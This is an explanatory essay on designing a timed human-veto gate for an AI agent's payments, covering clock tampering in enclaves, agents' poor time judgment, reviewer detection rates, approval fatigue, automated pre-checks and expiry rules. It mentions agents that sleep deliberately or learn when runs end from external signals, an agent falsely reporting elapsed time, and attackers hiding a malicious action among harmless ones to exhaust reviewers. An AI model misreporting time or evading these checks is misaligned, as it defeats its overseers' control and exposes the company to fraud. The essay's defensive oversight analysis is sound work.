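With three independent clocks, the company has to choose how many must show that four hours have passed before a payment is released. If all three must, an attacker has to speed up all of them, but a single stopped clock blocks every payment. If two are enough, one faulty clock can neither release a payment early nor delay it. But the clocks must not share a weak point. Three clocks on one virtual machine could all be wrong at once, because the same software controls them.

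### Clocks in trusted hardware

If the company doesn't trust the gate's operating system or its cloud provider, it can run the gate in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of the processor. An enclave shields a program's code and data from the rest of the machine, but protecting the program from a false clock has proved harder.

*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) explains that in the first version of Intel's SGX, a widely used enclave technology, the operating system handles every reading of the processor's counter and can change it. Newer versions let the enclave read the counter directly, but Nasrullah and Anwar point out that privileged software can still shift its value. They consider ARM's TrustZone better in this respect because it has its own secure counter. However, vulnerabilities in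 the software inside TrustZone can expose that counter.

Another design, T3E, takes the time from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip. An attacker who owns the chip can configure it to run up to 32.5% fast or slow, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. If it runs 32.5% fast, a four-hour guard opens after three hours and one minute.

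*Triad* (2023) instead connects several enclaves that check the time with each other and with outside servers. Each enclave also compares the counter with the time that certain processor instructions take, and shuts down if the two differ by more than 5%. That check alone would be too loose for the payment, because a clock that ran 5% fast throughout would shorten the wait by more than 11 minutes. *TriHaRd* (2025) was tested on three machines, one of them malicious. The malicious machine's counter jumped forward, and some of its messages arrived late.

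For most companies, a separate machine that the agent can't reach is simpler than trusted hardware and protects against the likelier threat, which is the agent itself. Trusted hardware is worthwhile if the company must also guard against its own administrators or its cloud provider, but the company should still compare the hardware's time with an independent source.

### Why the gate must not ask the agent

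Telling the agent to wait four hours before paying, or asking it how long a payment has been pending, relies on the agent's ability to judge time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents judge and control their own running time. Three agents each attempted 222 tasks three times, and were asked to work for a different period each time, from about a minute to 60 hours. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested period.

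| Agent | Runs on time | Typical factor by which runs missed the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 |

On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the requested period. At that rate, a four-hour wait would last 72 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had instructions to work, not to wait, and Fable mostly stopped when it had finished the task. Astra was far more accurate, but a guard shouldn't depend on a rule that only works for some models. The company might also replace the model without considering the delay.

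In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from the text it receives. With timestamps and other clues in view, Sol's answers were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. Without them, the factor was 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short question-answering tasks. On the other tasks, the factors without clues were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

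Even the accurate answers are unsafe for a gate, because they depend on text that someone else may have written. A fraudster could put false timestamps in an invoice or an e-mail to trick the agent into reporting that four hours had passed. An agent working for the fraudster could deliberately report a false time. If the agent has access to a reliable clock, the gate can read that clock directly.

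Designers of the gate also can't assume that an agent will lose track of a delay. Of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 included a deliberate sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. They also cite an investigation, apparently of internal OpenAI runs, in which agents used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. For their own measurements, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the timer outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran. The agent could check the time inside the sandbox but could not see or change the recorded time.

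## The reviewer: how soon people answer and how much they catch

Even with a sound gate and an accurate clock, a fraudulent $50,000 payment under a veto window goes out at 14:00 unless a person stops it. The reviewer has to learn that the payment is waiting, look at it before the window ends, and recognise that something is wrong. The chance of stopping the fraud is the product of the chances of these three events, each conditional on the ones before it. If reviewers recognise only one fraud in ten, they can't stop more than one in ten, even with a month-long window.

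The company has the most control over whether the reviewer learns of the payment. *DeepTriage* (2020) describes how cloud services alert their engineers. The alert system calls an on-call engineer about any serious incident, and calls a second one if the first doesn't answer. Incidents at the lowest of the five severity levels typically have a target of two to three days. If the company's software filed the payment at that level, the reviewer might read the notice after the payment had gone through.

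### How soon someone looks

The simplest model of response times is the exponential distribution. It assumes that a reviewer who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any other. If responses take m hours on average, the share that arrive within D hours is

1 − e^(−D/m).

With an average response time of two hours and a four-hour window, the share of payments answered in time is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. About one payment in seven reaches 14:00 without an answer. An eight-hour window would raise the share answered in time to 98%.

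The model assumes someone is always on duty. Suppose instead that reviewers work from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, and that the two-hour average response time counts only those hours. If the agent proposes the payment at 10:00, the chance of an answer in time is still 86%. At 16:00 only one working hour is left in the window, and the chance drops to 39%. At 18:00 on a Friday it is zero. If the agent proposes payments around the clock, the chance averages 24% over the week.

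Weekends can be very quiet. *Refactoring Technical Support to Reduce Interrupts of Developers* (2015) reports 3,446 messages on weekdays, 49 on Saturdays and 3 on Sundays in one developer-support channel. These figures measure activity, not response times, but a fraudster who guesses the pattern could send the invoice on a Friday afternoon so that the delay runs over the weekend.

The company could count only working hours toward the four-hour delay, so that a payment from 16:00 on Friday comes due at noon on Monday. A timed automaton's clocks can't stop for the weekend, so the gate would have to calculate the due time from a calendar, and the agent must not be able to edit that calendar.

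Real response times also tend to have a longer tail than in the exponential model. In Zhu and colleagues' coding logs, the longest 1% of people's pauses lasted more than 13.9 hours. In an exponential distribution with the same median, that cutoff would be about nine minutes.

A long tail of slow responses makes extending the review window less useful, though it doesn't necessarily lower the share of answers within four hours. Suppose nine in ten responses take an average of one hour and the rest take an average of eleven, which keeps the overall average at two hours. The share within four hours is then 91%, higher than before, but reaching 98% takes a window of almost 18 hours instead of eight.

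The few measurements from security work are encouraging. *How Good is Your Data?* (2019) gives response times for 52 security incidents, which ranged from 2 to 325 minutes and averaged 56. At that average, the exponential model puts nearly 99% of responses within four hours. However, response times leave out any incidents that nobody responded to, and an overall average doesn't show how quickly people respond on a Saturday night.

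If the gate calls a second reviewer after two hours without an answer, and both people take two hours on average, the chance that at least one answers by 14:00 rises from 86% to 95%. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, which is false on a public holiday.

### When payments have to queue

So far each payment has had the reviewer to itself. Now suppose that payments arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and that one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate of μ an hour. If handling times are exponential and λ is less than μ, the queue settles into a steady pattern. The chance that the reviewer finishes a payment within D hours of its arrival is then

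1 − e^(−(μ − λ)D).

For a reviewer who can handle ten payments an hour, and a four-hour window, the results are:

| Payments arriving per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Share with a decision within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | over 99% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 86% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 33% |

Between the last two rows, the load grows by only 4%, but the share of payments that get a timely decision falls by more than half. A reviewer who looks efficient because they are always busy is therefore a warning sign that many decisions may be coming too late.

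If payments arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue keeps growing. At 12 an hour, it grows by two every hour, so 40 payments are waiting after 20 working hours. Those take four hours to review, and from then on nearly every new payment misses its window. At exactly ten an hour the queue also grows without limit, but more slowly, because the reviewer can't recover time spent idle. A longer window only postpones the problem. The company needs more reviewers or fewer payments, for instance through a cap.

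Ten cases an hour is fast. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), first-tier security analysts spend about 10 minutes on an alert, and second-tier analysts spend up to two hours on the harder ones. Checking a new supplier's bank details by telephone may well resemble the second-tier work. If cases take two hours on average, a reviewer with no queue finishes 86% of them within four hours. If a new case also arrives every four hours on average, the share falls to 63%.

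A reviewer under pressure can also speed up by reading less. The formula then gives a better result, although the reviews have become worse.

Something like this may be happening in software development, where agents submit code as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*. The median time until someone merged or closed a request was 0.02 hours, or about a minute, for OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. People merged 83% of Codex's requests.

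In the same collection, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the requests and a recorded human review for only 16%. The share of requests whose code a person read is probably higher than 16%, because developers can read code without leaving a comment and may have read it before the agent opened the request.

### How much reviewers recognise

A reviewer who opens the payment in time may still approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this approval step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the commands instead.

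Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and let through six that the testers refused. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same.

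In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone is little evidence that people approve carelessly. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may just want the work done differently rather than have spotted a danger, but they have evidently read the plan. A reviewer who sees two large payments a week, each with its invoice attached, might treat them more like plans than like permission prompts.

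The experiment has clear limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result as it made that product the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. They could answer each prompt immediately, so the experiment did not test the effect of an enforced delay.

Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomised, and a model graded the harm.

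With 86% of responses arriving in time and a 13.6% detection rate, a four-hour veto window would stop about 12% of fraudulent payments (0.86 × 0.136). Extra time would help little when detection is this low. An unlimited window would raise the share stopped only to 13.6%, while a detection rate of 50% would raise it to 43% with the same four-hour window.

The 12% combines an assumed response time with results from software testers who were clicking through prompts, so it is not a forecast for the company. It also depends on the assumptions that the reviewer always learns of the payment and that people who answer late are as likely to spot a fraud as those who answer at once. It applies only to a veto window, because a gate that holds the payment until someone approves it also stops a fraud when nobody answers.

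Other experiments found much higher detection rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Some of the harmful requests looked innocent in isolation. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices.

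Participants approved 55% of harmful requests when shown a short description of the action. They approved 32.5% when shown the user's original restriction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when the same facts were organised around the action's consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests fell slightly across the designs, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

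In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

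| Experiment | What the reviewer saw | Harmful or unrequested actions stopped | Multiplied by 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a command | 13.6% | 12% |
| Hossain and colleagues | a short description | 45.0% | 39% |
| Yan | a plain-language description | 59.6% | 52% |
| Hossain and colleagues | the consequence, with linked evidence | 75.8% | 66% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, as were seven of Yan's 18 actions, so participants had constant reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to what someone who checks invoices sees.

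People in these experiments typically decided in seconds rather than hours. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the design, and Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. Better information improved detection there and added less than half a minute.

### Approval fatigue

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who must confirm many actions stop examining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of human approval.

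Some users respond by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a gate that either lets an action through or sends it to a human reviewer who gets tired. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 actions of coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With C = 50, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the gate sent 72% of all actions to the reviewer. At that setting, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared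 with 39% when the reviewer checked every action.

Such an optimum exists because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, so the simulation can't show where it lies for real people. Turan's reviewer also makes no mistakes at first, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, with C = 25, the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the gate sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster targeting the company could submit dozens of small, plausible invoices before the one for $50,000. A four-hour window at least lets the reviewer take breaks while clearing the queue.

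The company can look for signs of reviewer fatigue in its own records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer when the agent's actions become more complex. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. For example, a manager who needs the supplier's delivery this week is a poor choice to review the supplier's invoice.

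### Whether a forced wait improves judgment

A minimum delay might make people think harder as well as give them more time to answer. Researchers have tested this idea in other settings, with waits of a few seconds.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong. One group saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. The other group had a "cognitive forcing function", an obstacle meant to make people reason for themselves. Depending on the version, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, ask for it, or give their own answer first.

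When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without an obstacle and 48% of the time with one. Correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. The effects were moderate, at 0.36 and 0.66 standard deviations. People who had no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

Those figures combine all three obstacles. The experiment found no significant difference between the obstacles, so it doesn't show whether waiting works better or worse than the other two. The 30-second wait also came before people saw the AI's suggestion, when they could still form their own view, whereas the payment reviewer sees the agent's proposal at the start of the four-hour window. The gate could come closer to the experiment by prompting the reviewer to look up the supplier's account number before it displays the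 one the agent wants to pay.

In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues tested delays in security warnings. They gave 1,320 people an inbox of 15 e-mails, three of which contained phishing links to fraudulent websites. Some warnings disabled the link for two to five seconds. Others made people click on the link's true address inside the warning, a method called focused attention.

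People without a warning clicked on 87.5% of the phishing links. Among those who saw warnings, a delay reduced the click rate from 50.5% to 42.2%, and focused attention reduced it from 49.2% to 38.5%. Both effects were small (r = 0.07 and 0.12). Delays of two, three, four and five seconds did not differ significantly in the main test, though five seconds did slightly better in an exploratory analysis. Many participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in a study, so the click rates are probably higher than in real life.

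What people do during the wait seems to matter more than its length. *URL Inspection Tasks*, a study of 2,673 people, tested exercises such as retyping a link's domain name. The exercises significantly reduced successful phishing and worked best for the addresses that were hardest to judge.

The choice of exercise matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although participants considered them more helpful. Asking both kinds brought no further benefit. For the payment, a question about hidden assumptions might be "What makes you believe that this account belongs to the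 supplier?"

No published trial seems to have tested an enforced delay on people who review AI agents' actions. The closest work is Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, which reports a pilot study with students on comprehension gates. These gates check a person's understanding before their approval counts. Sabri describes human approval as one of the least measured safeguards for agents.

The short waits in the other experiments are also a poor guide to four hours, because nobody spends four hours looking at one payment. A long window would have to help in other ways, such as by giving the reviewer time to reconsider, a colleague time to notice the payment, or the supplier time to return a call. A trial could plant fake invoices, let half the reviewers release payments immediately, hold the other half's approvals for four hours, and count how many of the fakes each group stops.

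### An automated check before the person

If people recognise so few dangerous actions, software can screen actions first. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends an automated check that removes clear violations, so that reviewers see only the ambiguous cases. It also advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) examined pull requests that AI agents had both written and reviewed. The median time to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the two agents were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. An automated check would therefore fit easily into a four-hour window, even at night and on weekends.

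Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check, in which a fast filter screens each action that the standing rules haven't already allowed. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length before deciding. In an early evaluation, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

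The reviewer's workload depends on how many false alarms the check raises. If an agent proposed 720 payments an hour and the check had the same error rates as in Anthropic's evaluation, the fast filter alone would wrongly send the reviewer about 61 genuine payments an hour. Both stages together would send about three, which a reviewer who can handle ten an hour could easily manage.

The two-stage check would also give reviewers more reason to stay alert. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a person who reviews every payment rarely finds fraud, whereas about one in six of the alerts from the check would be real fraud. Error rates could be quite different for payments, so the company would have to measure its own.

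The company also has to decide who makes the final decision. One group in Yan's experiment had an automated check that referred suspicious actions to the user. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, but users blocked only 53.9% of them, no more than the people who had reviewed everything themselves.

Anthropic's experiment allows a similar calculation for a gate where either the person or the check can stop an action. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The person added almost nothing, but also did no harm, because a human approval couldn't override the check.

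For the $50,000 payment, the safer rule requires the check to pass, in addition to the reviewer's approval and the four-hour wait. An enforcer can guarantee this by blocking the commit until all three conditions hold. Genuine payments that the check rejects would need a slower route, such as approval by two people.

A fraudster can write an invoice to deceive an automated check as well as the agent. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the second model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it never reads the agent's arguments or the text of files and web pages. A check on payments could compare the account number with the company's records without reading the invoice's explanation of why the number changed.

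In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any such check could catch an ordinary-looking command that installs a malicious package. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

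An invoice with a fraudster's account number can look just as ordinary, to software and to people. The reviewer then needs information that isn't on the screen, and the best use of the four hours may be to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

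## When the window ends without an answer

If nobody has answered by 14:00, the company's expiry rule determines what the gate does with the $50,000 payment. The gate can let the payment proceed, cancel it, escalate it to another person or extend the window.

### Four expiry rules

In the payment automaton, the invariant x ≤ 4 forces a timeout if nobody has answered. The four rules differ in which state the timeout leads to, but all of them preserve the four-hour minimum delay.

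| Rule | Where the timeout leads | What it guarantees | What can stall | Who bears the cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Committed | an outcome by 14:00 | nothing | the company, if the invoice is fraudulent |
| Cancel | Cancelled | an outcome by 14:00, and no payment without approval | the supplier's money, if the invoice is genuine | the supplier |
| Escalate | a second reviewer's queue, with x reset | a request to a second person | the payment, if the last reviewer has no timeout | the second reviewer, and the supplier |
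| Extend | back to Pending, with x reset | more time to answer | the payment, if nothing limits the extensions | the supplier |

Escalation and extension only postpone the choice between paying and cancelling, so they need a final timeout that does one or the other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an escalation step with no such timeout. The agent resumes only when the higher authority responds, so it could wait forever. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer or a manager, with blocking as the usual fallback. In *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), the blogger elbruno limits extensions instead. His sample agent asks up to five times, waits five seconds each time, and then treats the action as denied. The denial holds for the rest of the prompt, so the agent can't ask again.

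Agent toolkits differ in their defaults. Microsoft's tutorial *Approval Workflows* denies an action after 300 seconds without an answer, though a developer can change this to "allow". *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose between ending the action and holding it. Agno's *Timeout* offers approve, skip and cancel (the default). However, Agno has no background timer, so the rule takes effect only when the workflow next resumes. In the automaton's terms, it has the guard but not the invariant, so a payment due at 14:00 could go out at 16:00 or never.

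A shorter timeout elsewhere can also override the company's rule. One AWS service ends an agent's session after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer stops the agent from answering health checks. AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* also recommends ending sessions that wait for user input. If the held payment existed only in the agent's session, it could be lost at 10:15. A gate that stores the payment outside the session avoids this.

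The cancel rule is the easiest to build safely, because its timer doesn't need to be able to release anything. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan added such a timer to SoundGate and tested it with a half-second limit. When nobody responded, the timer rejected the action, and the gate then refused both a resubmission and a valid but late approval. If the timer crashes, the action stays on hold. A timer for the proceed rule must be able to release payments, so a fault in it could send money early. In *Faramesh* (2026), even a human approval only triggers a fresh check of the action against the policy. A timeout that leads to payment should trigger the same check.

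### A silent reviewer and a delayed veto

Under the proceed rule, the gate lets the action take effect if no veto has arrived by the end of the window. But someone may have sent a veto that hasn't reached the gate.

Suppose messages can take any length of time to arrive. In one run, the reviewer never answers. In another, the reviewer vetoes the payment at 11:00, but a faulty mail server holds the veto until 15:00. At 14:00 the gate has received the same messages in both runs, so if it pays in the first, it also pays in the second, three hours after the veto. A week-long window has the same flaw, because a message could take eight days.

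Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson used this kind of uncertainty in a 1985 proof about programs that must agree on a value. If there is no limit on how slowly programs run or how late messages arrive, one program can't determine whether another "has died (stopped entirely) or is just running very slowly". They proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement under these conditions if even one program may fail. The gate's problem is simpler but has the same cause.

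Requiring approval removes most of the danger, since a lost approval only delays or cancels a payment. But a reviewer who approves at 10:02 and changes their mind at 11:30 still depends on the veto arriving by 14:00.

The company can also require a message instead of relying on silence. The reviewer's app could automatically send "no veto so far" at 14:00, and the gate would pay only after receiving it. If the connection delivers messages in order, any earlier veto will have arrived by then. But a broken connection would hold the payment indefinitely, so the company could no longer guarantee an outcome by 14:00.

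If delivery times have known limits, a veto window can guarantee the reviewer a minimum time to respond. Suppose a notice takes at most 10 minutes to reach the reviewer and a veto takes at most one minute to return. The reviewer then hears of the payment by 10:10, and every veto sent by 13:59 counts. That leaves at least 3 hours 49 minutes, and the countdown on the reviewer's screen should end at 13:59. To give reviewers a full four hours, the company would have to set D to 4 hours 11 minutes.

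British law on money laundering has a veto window of this kind. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, which protects the bank from prosecution for making the payment. Section 335 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, *Appropriate consent* (2019), lets the bank treat silence as consent after seven working days. A refusal counts only if the bank receives it before then, regardless of when the agency sent it. The agency therefore has good reason to phone before it confirms a refusal by e-mail, according to its *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025), which also advises banks to use a shared mailbox in case someone is on leave.

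*AGNT2* (2026) shows how to derive a window when every step has a time limit. It proposes a blockchain for AI agents on which anyone has an hour to challenge a batch of transactions. A challenger needs up to five minutes to fetch the data, one to find the error, one to build the proof and five to submit it. The total is 12 minutes, and the window is five times that. This calculation works because the challenger is a program, but nobody can put a comparable limit on how long a person takes to look at an invoice.

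An attacker may also delay a veto on purpose. Optimistic rollups, services that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain, treat a result as valid unless someone challenges it within about seven days. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, studied an attacker who bribes the operators that add new blocks to leave a challenge out. In their simplest model, the defender has a budget B and must get N messages into T blocks. An attacker can prevent this only with a budget of at least

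B(T − N + 1)/N.

If one message is enough, the attacker needs T times the defender's budget, where T is the number of blocks in the window. With a new block every 12 seconds, T is 1,200 for a four-hour window and 50,400 for a seven-day window.

A longer window helps here because the attacker has to pay again for every block. But someone who has taken over the company's mail server can suppress a veto for a week with little more effort than for an hour, so a second route, such as a telephone line to the gate's operator, would help more than a longer window. Reviewers should also veto early. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) points out that blocking a message costs much less when the message is sent close to the deadline. *Dave* (2024) notes that without a deadline, an attacker could stall a dispute forever.

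### When the veto and the release arrive together

A veto may reach the gate just as the payment comes due. SoundGate handles requests one at a time under a single lock, so it always processes either the veto or the release first. If the veto is first, the payment never goes out; otherwise, the gate rejects the veto as too late.

If a veto and the timeout coincide, the company should honour the veto, because holding a payment by mistake delays it, but releasing one by mistake can lose $50,000. At 14:00 the gate should process every veto it has received before it releases anything. In the automaton, the veto edge can stay enabled up to and including the moment x reaches four hours, and the timeout can follow one second later. The modeller must then also extend the invariant by one second, or time in the model will stop at 14:00.

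The reviewer's screen should show "vetoed" only after the gate has confirmed the veto. A reviewer whose veto came too late needs to know at once, because a call to the bank may still recover the money.

A reviewer who is still making enquiries at 13:55 can freeze the payment instead of deciding in a hurry. British law has a similar provision. After a refusal, the bank must wait 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 31 days at a time and 186 days in total. If the authorities apply before the period ends, the freeze continues for up to 31 more days while the court decides. To get an extension, they must show that the investigation is making diligent progress and needs more time. The company could require a reason for each extension too, so that a reviewer can't prolong a freeze by doing nothing.

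### How long a veto window should be

Since people's response times have no firm limit, any veto window will miss some answers. The company can still choose the window that costs least on average. Let

- p be the chance that a payment is harmful;
- L be the loss if a harmful payment goes out;
- q be the chance that a reviewer who looks at a harmful payment recognises it;
- τ be the average response time, with exponential response times;
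- c be the cost of each hour's wait, such as late fees and lost discounts.

A window of length D stops a harmful payment with probability q(1 − e^(−D/τ)). The expected cost per payment is therefore

pL(1 − q(1 − e^(−D/τ))) + cD.

One more hour of waiting always costs c, but it prevents less and less harm, because most reviewers who are going to answer have already done so. The cost is lowest where the two balance:

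(pLq/τ)e^(−D/τ) = c.

Solving for D gives the best window,

D* = τ ln(pLq/(cτ)),

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose one payment in a hundred is harmful, a harmful payment loses $50,000, reviewers take two hours on average and each hour's wait costs $10. Without a window, the expected loss is $500 per payment. The formula then gives:

| Detection rate q | Best window D* | Answers in time | Expected cost per payment |
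|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 hours | 92% | $321 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 2.4 hours | 71% | $476 |

The best window is shorter with the worse reviewer because an extra hour still costs $10 but prevents only about a quarter as much harm. Improving the reviewer is worthwhile, since raising the detection rate from 13.6% to 50% saves about $156 per payment. Moving from the company's four-hour window to the ideal one saves less than $5 with either reviewer, so four hours is close enough.

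With a detection rate of 50%, the best window grows to a maximum of 9.2 hours as reviewers get slower, then shrinks as they get slower still. Once the average response takes 25 hours, waiting isn't worthwhile.

The window is also zero for small payments. With the other figures unchanged, a veto window is worth its cost only for payments above $4,000 at the higher detection rate and about $14,700 at the lower one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking data that software has read from documents. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error.

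The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. If a review costs r dollars, pLq becomes pLq − r. At the lower detection rate, a $30 review shortens the best window from 2.4 hours to 1.3. Each review also delays everything behind it in the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) therefore adds a congestion cost that rises faster as the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds that below a certain level of risk, a review isn't worth the delay to other work.

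The company can also reduce the cost of waiting. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent continues with other tasks while one of its actions awaits approval. If that halved c to $5, the best window at the higher detection rate would grow from 5.1 hours to 6.4.

All of this assumes that harmful payments arrive at random times. If a fraudster times the invoice for a Friday evening, a five-hour window won't stop it. Extending the window to 64 hours, until Monday morning, would cost at least $640 per payment in waiting, more than the $500 it is meant to protect. Counting only working hours, much as the British notice period counts working days, is cheaper because a payment proposed on a Tuesday morning doesn't wait as long. Fraudsters may also adapt to the window, so if a company shortens it because fraud is rare, fraud may become more common.

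### When waiting does the damage

Some decisions cause harm for as long as they are pending, unlike a payment, which does no harm while the gate holds it. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation, where a post stays either up or down while it waits for review, and a wrong default adds to the loss in every period. Stopping an attack is a more extreme case, because if an agent has to wait four hours to revoke a stolen key, the thief has four hours to use it.

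On September 29, 2021, the cryptocurrency lending service Compound put into effect an update that its users had approved. A bug in the update let some users claim far too many COMP tokens, the service's own currency. Robert Leshner, the founder, said that nobody could switch off the payouts and that any change needed a seven-day process, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. The delay was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through, as Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains, but it also held up the repair.

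Leshner first put the maximum loss at 280,000 tokens, the amount the faulty program held. While the repair waited, someone moved more tokens into the program, and ForkLog reports that the number at risk rose to 490,000. Within hours, community members had drafted a proposal to suspend the payouts, but its author withdrew it because it would have broken other services. The repair took effect on October 8, nine days after the bug. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), users returned 163,000 tokens, but about 200,000 were still missing in mid-October. At the price of $317 in CBS News' *Crypto marketplace sent $90 million to users, thanks to a bug*, the missing tokens were worth about $63 million.

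An emergency route could have shortened the wait. In a newsletter on the incident, Tally suggested a fast track with a much shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Arbitrum, a large rollup, gives emergency powers to an elected council of 12, as BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* (2026) describes. In April 2026, days after a $292 million theft from the service Kelp DAO, the council froze part of the stolen money, worth about $71 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it.

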